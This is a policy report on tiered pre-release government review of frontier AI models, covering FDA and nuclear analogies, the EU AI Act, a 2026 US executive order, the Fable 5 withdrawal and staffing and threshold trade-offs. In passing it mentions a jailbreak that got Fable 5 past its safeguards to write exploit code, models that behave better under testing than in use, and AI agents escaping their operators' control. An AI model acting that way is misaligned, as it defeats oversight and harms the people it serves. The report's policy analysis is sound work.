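# Tiered and expedited review of AI models before release

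## What tiered review is and how AI models are reviewed now

Tiered review is a form of regulation in which the depth or speed of a government's examination depends on the risk a product poses. In outline, an AI model that is a large advance in capability would go through *full review*, the complete set of tests, documents and decisions that a regime requires before release. A less capable model, or a small step up from one that reviewers already know, would take an *expedited* track. The *tier boundary* is the rule that determines which level of review a model gets. Regulators of drugs, medical devices and nuclear plants have sorted their work this way for decades. How to sort AI models became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when the US government forced one company's newest models offline and asked another company to hold back its newest models, with no published rule for deciding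 which models to treat this way.

### Frontier models and how reviewers test them

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced models of its day, according to the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Because the definition is relative, a model can stop being a frontier model when better ones are released, even if it hasn't changed. The article puts three US developers clearly in the lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

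*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. For the most common model design, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can calculate training compute before any testing, which is much of its appeal to lawmakers, but it is an indirect and sometimes poor measure of what a model can do.

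A *capability evaluation* tests a model's dangerous abilities directly. Testers give the model tasks related to a particular danger, such as breaking into software or helping to make a weapon, and record how far it gets. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards or stricter review become necessary. One example is OpenAI's Cyber Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that, in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit, but did not on its own produce a working attack from start to finish under the conditions tested. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, but added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way in which people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

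That caveat matters because a model may fail a test it could have passed if the testers had tried harder. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do, through better prompts, more attempts, more computing time and extra software tools. A finding that a model cannot do something is less reliable when the elicitation was weak.

Before release, a thorough reviewer gets access to a near-final version of the model, preferably both with and without its safeguards. The reviewer runs capability evaluations on the unprotected version and compares the results with the thresholds. The reviewer then tests the safeguards by looking for *jailbreaks*, techniques that get round a model's protections, and assessing how much each one unblocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one specific behaviour, from a universal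 one, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. The reviewer also reads the developer's own test results and its plans for monitoring misuse. Someone must then decide whether to release the model, release it with conditions, or delay it. In the United States in 2026, the people who ran the tests had little say in that decision.

### Two meanings of "expedited"

An expedited track can be faster (reviewers examine the same evidence sooner), lighter (they ask for less evidence), or both. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs and many medical devices may go on sale, has a well-established example of a faster track and of a lighter one.

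The FDA can grant priority review to a drug that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. This shortens the agency's target for a decision from ten months to six, but the manufacturer must still prove safety and effectiveness to the same standard. Most moderate-risk medical devices instead go through a lighter review called clearance. The manufacturer shows *substantial equivalence* between the new device and one already on the market, called its predicate, usually without new clinical trials.

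The FDA gives priority review to major advances, where delay harms patients most. Proposals for AI usually do the reverse, with a quick path for minor changes and a slow one for major changes, so the FDA's clearance process for medical devices is a closer model for AI than priority review.

Suppose full review consists of twelve tests and takes 30 days. A faster track might run all twelve in ten days by using more testers. A lighter track might run four and reuse the other eight results from a model that has already had full review. The faster track needs more staff, but it can still catch a dangerous new ability that only one of the eight skipped tests would reveal, which the lighter track would miss.

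The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civil nuclear reactors. It follows what nuclear regulators call a *graded approach*, in which the depth of review depends on how much the item under review matters to safety. Its reviews are also "risk-informed", meaning that staff consider how likely various failures are to lead to an accident, alongside older engineering rules and margins. Reactors run for decades and their operators keep altering them, so the NRC has had to decide which changes need its approval in advance. AI developers raise the same problem much more often, because they revise their models every few months.

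### The European Union

As of the end of 2026, neither EU law nor US federal law requires developers in general to get government approval before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act does set two levels of duty. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds a set threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, running its own evaluations, fining providers and, if necessary, ordering them to restrict or withdraw a model.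 The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

### Executive Order 14409

The EU has a statute, while the United States has an executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes it as his administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3 covers review.

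Under section 3(a), agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting other officials. Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

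The order's 30-day access window comes before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Accounts of the order often describe it as a window before public release, but the order sets no period between release to those partners and general availability.

In effect, the order already has two tiers, covered and not covered. The boundary between them is secret and depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at biology would not be covered. The order also doesn't address updates, so developers can't tell from it whether a slightly improved version of a covered model has to go through the whole review again.

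The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review period may be too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, act as independent assessors, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Every assessment would then need more time and staff.

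### June and July 2026

The government acted against two Anthropic models before the order's framework existed. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the Commerce Department used national security export controls against both, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

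According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested reproduced the exploit demonstration, even Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the government withdrew a model over an ability that anyone could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic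 had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the directive gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders have only Anthropic's analysis.

Access came back in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. In a post quoted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His use of "approve" is odd because the US has no preclearance requirement.

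The episode was closer to a recall than to pre-release review. By Anthropic's account, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had both helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. A weakness in those safeguards triggered the episode, with no change in the model's capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so tiers based only on raw capability would treat them alike, even though Fable was open to the public and Mythos only to a few vetted partners.

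OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but wrote that it should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. By 8 July the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

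GPT-5.6 was a series of three models, and the preview held back all of them. Sol was the new flagship. Terra, according to OpenAI, performed about as well as the existing GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna was the cheapest. Terra might have qualified for an expedited track under a tiered system, but a reviewer would have had to check its ability to exploit software, which was what worried the government. Matching GPT-5.5 in general performance doesn't establish that Terra matched it in that ability, and OpenAI reported strong gains for all three models on a test of exploiting software when they had more time to reason.

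### Voluntary review or licensing

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". He argues that the president now determines what standards frontier models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have them, without explicit authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. He grants that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together do. He also argues that the treatment of Anthropic acts as a threat to every other developer. Conner writes that experts across the political spectrum describe the system the same way. He used the term again in October in Lawfare, a legal publication.

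He also sees a stark contradiction between the June controls and the order's bar on licensing. That overstates the conflict, at least on the order's wording. Section 3(c) limits what section 3 itself can authorise, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. The Commerce Department could therefore act against Anthropic ten days after the signing without breaching the order. This means the bar on licensing protects developers much less than it seems to.

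"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of June and July. One company lost its product until officials were satisfied, and another, after seeing this, waited for permission that no law required. But two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system, and the framework that might settle the question is not public. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the White House had finished the framework and would discuss it with industry the next day, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that nobody outside could say, among other things, which models it covers.

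Some critics still think the government should be able to restrict models. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. In its statement protesting the directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

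### The federal testing centre

The main civilian office for testing frontier models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

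The latest change follows Executive Order 14434, which told the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The Pentagon renamed its AI office on 13 November. According to guidance to the Marine Corps under the order, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies and does not change the existing rules on their use.

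Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the centre tested Anthropic's model days before the June withdrawal, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Neither agencies nor developers have a legal duty to heed the centre. Also in June, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, so others cannot easily check Anthropic's claim that CAISI researchers found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

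Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found on 8 November that the centre still had no permanent director and was still not publishing. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart by the AP's reckoning. (Transformer, in July, made the gap nearer to a sixth.)

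It still produces guidance. In October, it joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control during training or evaluation, ExecutiveGov reported. A new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, has taken over the wider question of federal oversight. Trump announced it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported that the Force has 120 days to produce recommendations, making them due at the beginning of February 2027 if the period is counted from the announcement.

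## Whether to sort models into tiers at all

The US government has three broad options for its next set of rules. It could give every model the same review, vary the review with the model's risk, or stop examining individual models and supervise the companies that build them.

Almost nobody wants officials to review every small model that a start-up or a student puts online, so proposals for a single review nearly always limit it to frontier models. These proposals therefore already have two levels, full review and no review, as does Executive Order 14409. The remaining question is whether to add a lighter level in between. Most of the argument is about using it to loosen the system, by sparing some frontier models the full review, but it could also tighten the system by giving some check to models that now get none.

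### Scarce reviewers, delay and uneven risk

The most obvious reason for tiers is a shortage of reviewers. The federal testing centre had about $15 million to spend in fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to give it more. This included its annual $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan. Besides reviewing new models, the centre has to use that money to develop standards, track foreign AI and advise other agencies. The institute estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million. The president requested $27 million for 2027, close to the cost of the minimal version. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI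 security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. For comparison, US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

More money wouldn't quickly produce more reviewers. Besides elicitation, a good evaluation requires testers to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning, because they can't tell from a benchmark score whether the model really solved a problem, or failed only because the question was faulty. People who can do this are in demand at the companies they would be reviewing, and the institute thinks the centre would have to pay senior researchers more than the usual civil service maximum.

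Even supporters of compulsory review concede that delay is also a drawback. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that frontier models come out on a timescale of months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years. His example is a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the cost of drug regulation comes from the experiments that a firm has to run beforehand, and only a small part comes from the agency's own decision. A lighter track would therefore save developers a good deal of work as well as time.

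This justifies tiers only because some releases are riskier than others. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were so much better at cyberattacks than earlier models that, in the days after their release in spring 2026, the White House hurriedly set up a task force and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. A slightly cheaper version of an existing model would not prompt such a response.

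### A staffing illustration

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the cost of an employee. Suppose that developers release sixty frontier models a year and that full review of each takes 120 person-days. Reviewing all sixty takes 7,200 person-days, so the agency needs about 33 reviewers if each works 220 days a year.

Now suppose the agency gives full review to only ten models and a lighter review of 15 person-days to the other fifty. The total falls to 1,950 person-days (1,200 + 750), or about nine reviewers. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, nine reviewers would cost about $3.2 million a year. The 33 reviewers would cost $11.6 million, which is more than Congress gives the testing centre for all its work.

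The saving brings a risk, because some models will be sorted into the wrong tier. Suppose two of the fifty belong in the upper tier because each has a dangerous ability, but nobody noticed it when sorting them. Full review catches 90% of such models and the lighter review catches 40%. The agency would expect to miss 0.2 of them a year (2 × 0.1) if both had full review, and 1.2 (2 × 0.6) if both had the lighter review. Tiers would therefore let through one extra dangerous model a year on average.

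If the agency has nine reviewers but no tiers, each of the sixty models gets 32.5 days. The two misplaced models get more review time, but the ten that would have had 120 days each get less. A 32.5-day review catches about 59% of dangerous models if each doubling of review time adds the same amount to the catch rate, but about 48% if each extra day adds the same amount. If the ten models in the upper tier are dangerous too, there are twelve dangerous models in all.

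| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Reviewers | Expected misses a year, out of 12 dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Full review for all sixty | 33 | 1.2 |
| Ten full reviews, fifty lighter ones | 9 | 2.2 |
| The same review time spread evenly over all sixty | 9 | 5.0 to 6.2 |

With nine reviewers, sorting the models is much better than spreading the reviewers evenly, even if the sorting is fairly bad. Under the doubling assumption, the even spread would do better only if the agency put at least eight of the twelve dangerous models on the wrong track. If every day of review is equally useful, picking the ten models at random would do as well as the even spread, so any sorting better than chance is an improvement.

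The number of misses depends mostly on how many dangerous models are put on the lighter track and how many of them the lighter review catches. With six misplaced models instead of two, the lighter track would miss 3.6 a year. With two misplaced models and a lighter review that caught 70%, it would miss 0.6. Staffing costs depend mainly on the size of the upper tier, and enlarging that tier is fairly cheap. An agency unsure about ten of the fifty models could give all ten full review by hiring about five more people, for roughly $1.7 million a year. If the two misplaced models were among the ten, the extra misses would disappear.

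Giving every model a full review would take 33 reviewers instead of nine, which would cost about $8.4 million more a year and catch one more dangerous model. That is a low price if the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, which weakens the common argument for tiers that full review costs too much. The better arguments are that an agency can't find 24 more skilled reviewers at short notice, and that full review would delay fifty releases, 48 of them harmless.

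The catch rates are the weakest inputs because nobody knows the real ones for AI. An agency that doesn't know how much its lighter review misses can't tell whether the lighter track is safe.

### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

The missing catch rates are part of a wider problem that Carpenter and Ezell describe. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. The two examine what they call approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests before a product's release and uses the results to decide whether to allow it.

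They argue that drug approval works because of conditions that took most of a century to develop. The regulator can identify the product, which is a molecule. It knows which firms are developing new drugs and can see whether they have run the required tests. It also knows most of what could go wrong. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and can measure it and estimate its probability from large trials.

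AI is a poor match for drug-style review. Developers and customers can train a model further after release or build new software around it. Either may change the risks, so it's often unclear when a model counts as a new product. No measure of a model's catastrophic risk is as well established as the measures of liver damage used in drug testing. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not assume a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during testing than in ordinary use.

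Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its requirements. Five years after its 2008 drug approvals, firms had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. That should worry anyone designing a track that gives AI developers quick approval in return for a promise to test more later.

Most of these problems affect any kind of review, but tiers make it harder to define a new product, because the regulator has to decide how new a model is as well as whether it is new. A lighter review that reuses earlier results works only if the two models are similar enough to compare. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients with the same hip implant, but two versions of an AI model may share a name and a basic design and still differ in the ability that worries the reviewer.

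Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation for AI. The FDA's powers grew gradually. A 1906 law let the government inspect and remove drugs already on sale, review before sale began in the 1930s, and firms didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators might likewise start with registration and reporting rules and learn from them what to test for. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst harms might be hard to recover from, so regulators who go slowly would learn too late.

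Their paper is also two years old, and tests of cyber capability have become more concrete since then, as OpenAI's browser tests show. A comparable test for whether a model will escape its operators' control is much harder to devise. A regulator could therefore be justified in sorting models by cyber risk well before it could sort them by every risk it cares about.

### Who should be able to stop a release

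Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments now know enough to go beyond reporting rules. In 2023 and 2024 he thought binding rules would probably create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded him that disclosure was no longer enough.

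He now wants the government to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas, subject to protections against political favouritism.

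The proposal is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which Anthropic released with the essay, doesn't require certification for each model. A developer publishes its test results on release, and an independent evaluator regularly reviews the company's overall risk report. The framework also lists several ways to give an agency power over releases. Under one, the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under another, it would have to go to court.

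Anthropic's framework also contains tiers, though not by that name. A developer has to publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, only if the model is "materially more capable" than the developer's earlier models in one of the four areas, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Other releases appear only in a general risk report every six months. The framework does not specify who judges what is material, so in practice the developer would judge this first.

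OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, and most of the thresholds and assessment bodies the proposal relies on do not exist yet. Anthropic concedes that its own plan has a similar weakness, because there is no mature field of independent evaluators. Until there is one, a strict gate would either delay releases for months or become a formality.

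Sexton wants a stricter review than either company does. Every new frontier model would need an independent evaluation before launch, and a model that failed could not go on sale. His "tiered" system would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access to models first, but it would not include a lighter review. His main concern is consistency. Under a voluntary system, a developer can withdraw at any time, and the government can treat similar companies differently. He contrasts the suspension of Fable 5 with the lack of any action against GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable.

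He would give the job either to the federal testing centre, funded with at least $100 million a year, or to private auditors licensed by the government. That budget would pay for the 33 reviewers in the illustration several times over. He admits that a government agency would be slow and open to White House interference, and that auditors paid by the developers might approve whatever they see. He also complains that neither of the two bills in Congress that would create such auditors requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked.

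Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, doubts that a law could stop officials from playing favourites. He expects that any agency with power over releases would come under the influence of the companies it regulates, punish firms that the administration dislikes, and leave everyone unsure of the rules. He thinks the temptation to retaliate is especially strong with AI because people use it to produce speech. Still, he considers the present arrangement worse in some ways than a formal licensing system, which would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. He writes that the FDA's process "guarantees due process", which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the FDA has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons.

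That complaint is a serious objection to tiers in particular, because an official who can choose a model's track can punish its developer without refusing anything. Moving the model to full review for a few weeks as a competitor launches would be enough, and it would look like caution, whereas a refusal would attract headlines and probably a lawsuit. The best protection is a tier boundary that the developer, its competitors and a court can all check. The executive order doesn't provide this because its threshold is secret.

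It would also help if the people applying the boundary had some independence from politicians, but the United States seems to be moving the other way. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the testing centre to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

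The best reply to Londoño is that blocking a vetting law would not remove the power he fears. The government used export controls against Fable 5 without such a law and could do so again. He more or less accepts this, since he ends by urging Congress to set up a process by law, with clear limits on the risks it covers.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose to avoid most of the sorting by regulating companies. Their rules would apply, for instance, to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. The company might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially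 increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm.

US law already regulates many banks and insurers as whole companies, because their products change quickly and depend on how the firm is run. Regulators approve drugs one by one, but a drug takes years to develop and doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking. A regulator of companies wouldn't need a legal definition of a new model, which they consider close to unworkable because it would either cover every minor tweak or risk missing changes that matter.

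They also point to dangers that no review of a single model would find. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. Two models can also be riskier together than either is alone. One might be a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and the other a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Reviewers who looked at each separately could pass both.

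Under this approach, a small staff could also get to know every US firm working at the frontier, since there are only five to ten. This may also be the easiest of the three options to get through a legislature. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers AI laws and bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that follow existing industry practice have become law.

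A company might try to escape the rules by dividing its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply persuasively that banking law already takes into account who controls a group of firms, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such a trick would be obvious. They say they have no very good answer for smaller developers. If dangerous abilities become cheap to build, a spending threshold will miss many of the firms that have them.

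A further weakness is that the proposal still requires a judgement much like sorting models into tiers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that nothing in law would depend on telling new models from old ones, but developers would have to report between intervals if a decision was likely to bring a *substantial* gain in capability, and they would judge that themselves. If a developer gets it wrong, the regulator may not find out until the next regular report, by which time the model could have been in public use for months.

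Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out model-level requirements in a system that mainly regulates companies, and Anthropic's framework combines requirements for companies and models. It covers only developers that train models above a compute threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It requires more of them for some models than for others. A government could similarly use company-level rules for security and internal controls and reserve its reviewers for those companies' riskiest releases. It would still need a way to identify those releases before anyone had fully tested them.

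## What to sort models by

A regulator has to sort a model before anyone has fully tested it, so it needs a measure that takes less work than full review. The main candidates are the compute used in training, the results of some capability tests, the size of the developer, the number of users and the form of release. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute is much easier to measure than capability or risk, but a rule based on a proxy for a proxy can easily stop serving its purpose.

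### Training compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. The EU's notification rule relies on this estimate. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold for systemic risk or expecting to meet it. Calculating compute takes very little work, and a regulator can check the result against the developer's records.

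The EU uses two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the "high impact capabilities" that bring heavier duties. The hypothetical model described earlier, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data, took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the second threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just above.

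American policymakers have mostly chosen a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used it for reporting requirements. It also appears in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024; in SB 53, which California passed into law the next year; and in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill now before Congress. When SB 1047 was under debate, the most capable models had used at most 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the American threshold was meant for the next generation of models, while the EU's covered the leading ones at the time.

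Biden's order set a far lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A single threshold for all models would have been too high for biological models or too low for the rest.

Compute thresholds can include models they shouldn't and miss models they should include, as LawAI (the same institute) told California's policy advisers in comments on a draft report. The Commission's guidelines give several examples of models that a compute threshold would wrongly include. A system that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, and neither is one that only plays chess or forecasts the weather. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions on both sides of its threshold of 10²³ operations.

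Sorting models by training compute could miss a dangerous one, which is worse than including a harmless one. The best-known evidence is a September 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model. A regulator that ranked the two by compute would have examined the weaker one more closely. Epoch attributed GPT-5's lower compute to OpenAI putting more effort into *post-training*, the further training after the main run, on a smaller model. One common kind of post-training rewards the model for solving problems correctly, which can greatly improve its reasoning with a small part of the total compute.

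This is an estimate, because OpenAI doesn't publish the figures. The comparison shows that compute is a poor way to rank models near the frontier, but it doesn't show that a low compute threshold would miss them. Both models almost certainly used more than 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's threshold would have covered both.

*Distillation* is harder for a low compute threshold to handle. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability using a fraction of the compute. The European Commission's guidelines partly close this gap, because a distilled model counts as general-purpose if the original did (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*). But a company that distils a competitor's model may have no way of knowing how much compute the original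 took.

Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which uses computation at run time and adds nothing to the training total. A training-compute threshold would treat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models the same however long they worked on each problem, although extra time made them much better at exploiting software.

### Dangerous capability

Capability tests avoid these problems because they measure what a model can do, however it gained those abilities. But nobody can test a model until most of its training is finished, by which time the developer has spent the money and probably has a launch date in mind. A 120-day full review would also cost about $190,000 in staff time alone, at the salary used in the earlier staffing illustration. That is little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but the reviewers couldn't work on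 anything else during that time.

General benchmarks are a compromise between measuring compute and testing for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a three-tier system for deciding who may use which models, and rank benchmarks above compute and below tests for specific dangers in both accuracy and cost. A model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training, and the scores no longer separate good models once they all get nearly full marks. A general benchmark can also miss a model that is ordinary at most things but exceptional at one dangerous thing. Toh and Jain would let the tests for specific dangers decide which models go into the top tier, which seems right.

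Executive Order 14409 sorts models only by their cyber capabilities. Its text in the Federal Register directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn its own result without seeing the threshold. Biden's order had a wider definition, which covered models that could substantially help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It included models even if safeguards blocked those abilities. But it left "high levels of performance" undefined, and in practice relied on the compute figure until the Commerce Department produced something better.

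Sorting models directly by risk would require most of the work of a full review, because a reviewer would have to estimate how likely people are to misuse a model, how well its safeguards will hold and how much damage would follow. Risk is still the best measure in principle, since it would let a highly capable but well-protected model through quickly and would distinguish Fable 5 from the less protected Mythos 5.

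Reviewers could also sort models by novelty, which is an attractive option for tiered review. US law already treats chemicals this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that firms have made in the country, and anything not on the list is "new" and needs review. AI models could similarly leave the upper tier as reviewers became familiar with them. But reviewers can tell whether a chemical is new by checking the list, while a new AI model may differ from a familiar one in ways that only testing would reveal.

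### The developer's size

Revenue and spending are easy to check from a company's accounts. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test. The frameworks proposed by Anthropic and by Ball and Ramakrishnan cover only large developers.

A test based on company size protects students and start-ups from rules written for OpenAI, and it lets the regulator know in advance which companies to watch. But it can't sort a single company's models, because Anthropic's revenue is the same whether it is releasing Mythos 5 or the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Revenue also lags behind ability, so a new company could spend heavily on a dangerous model before it had any customers and stay below a revenue threshold until after the release.

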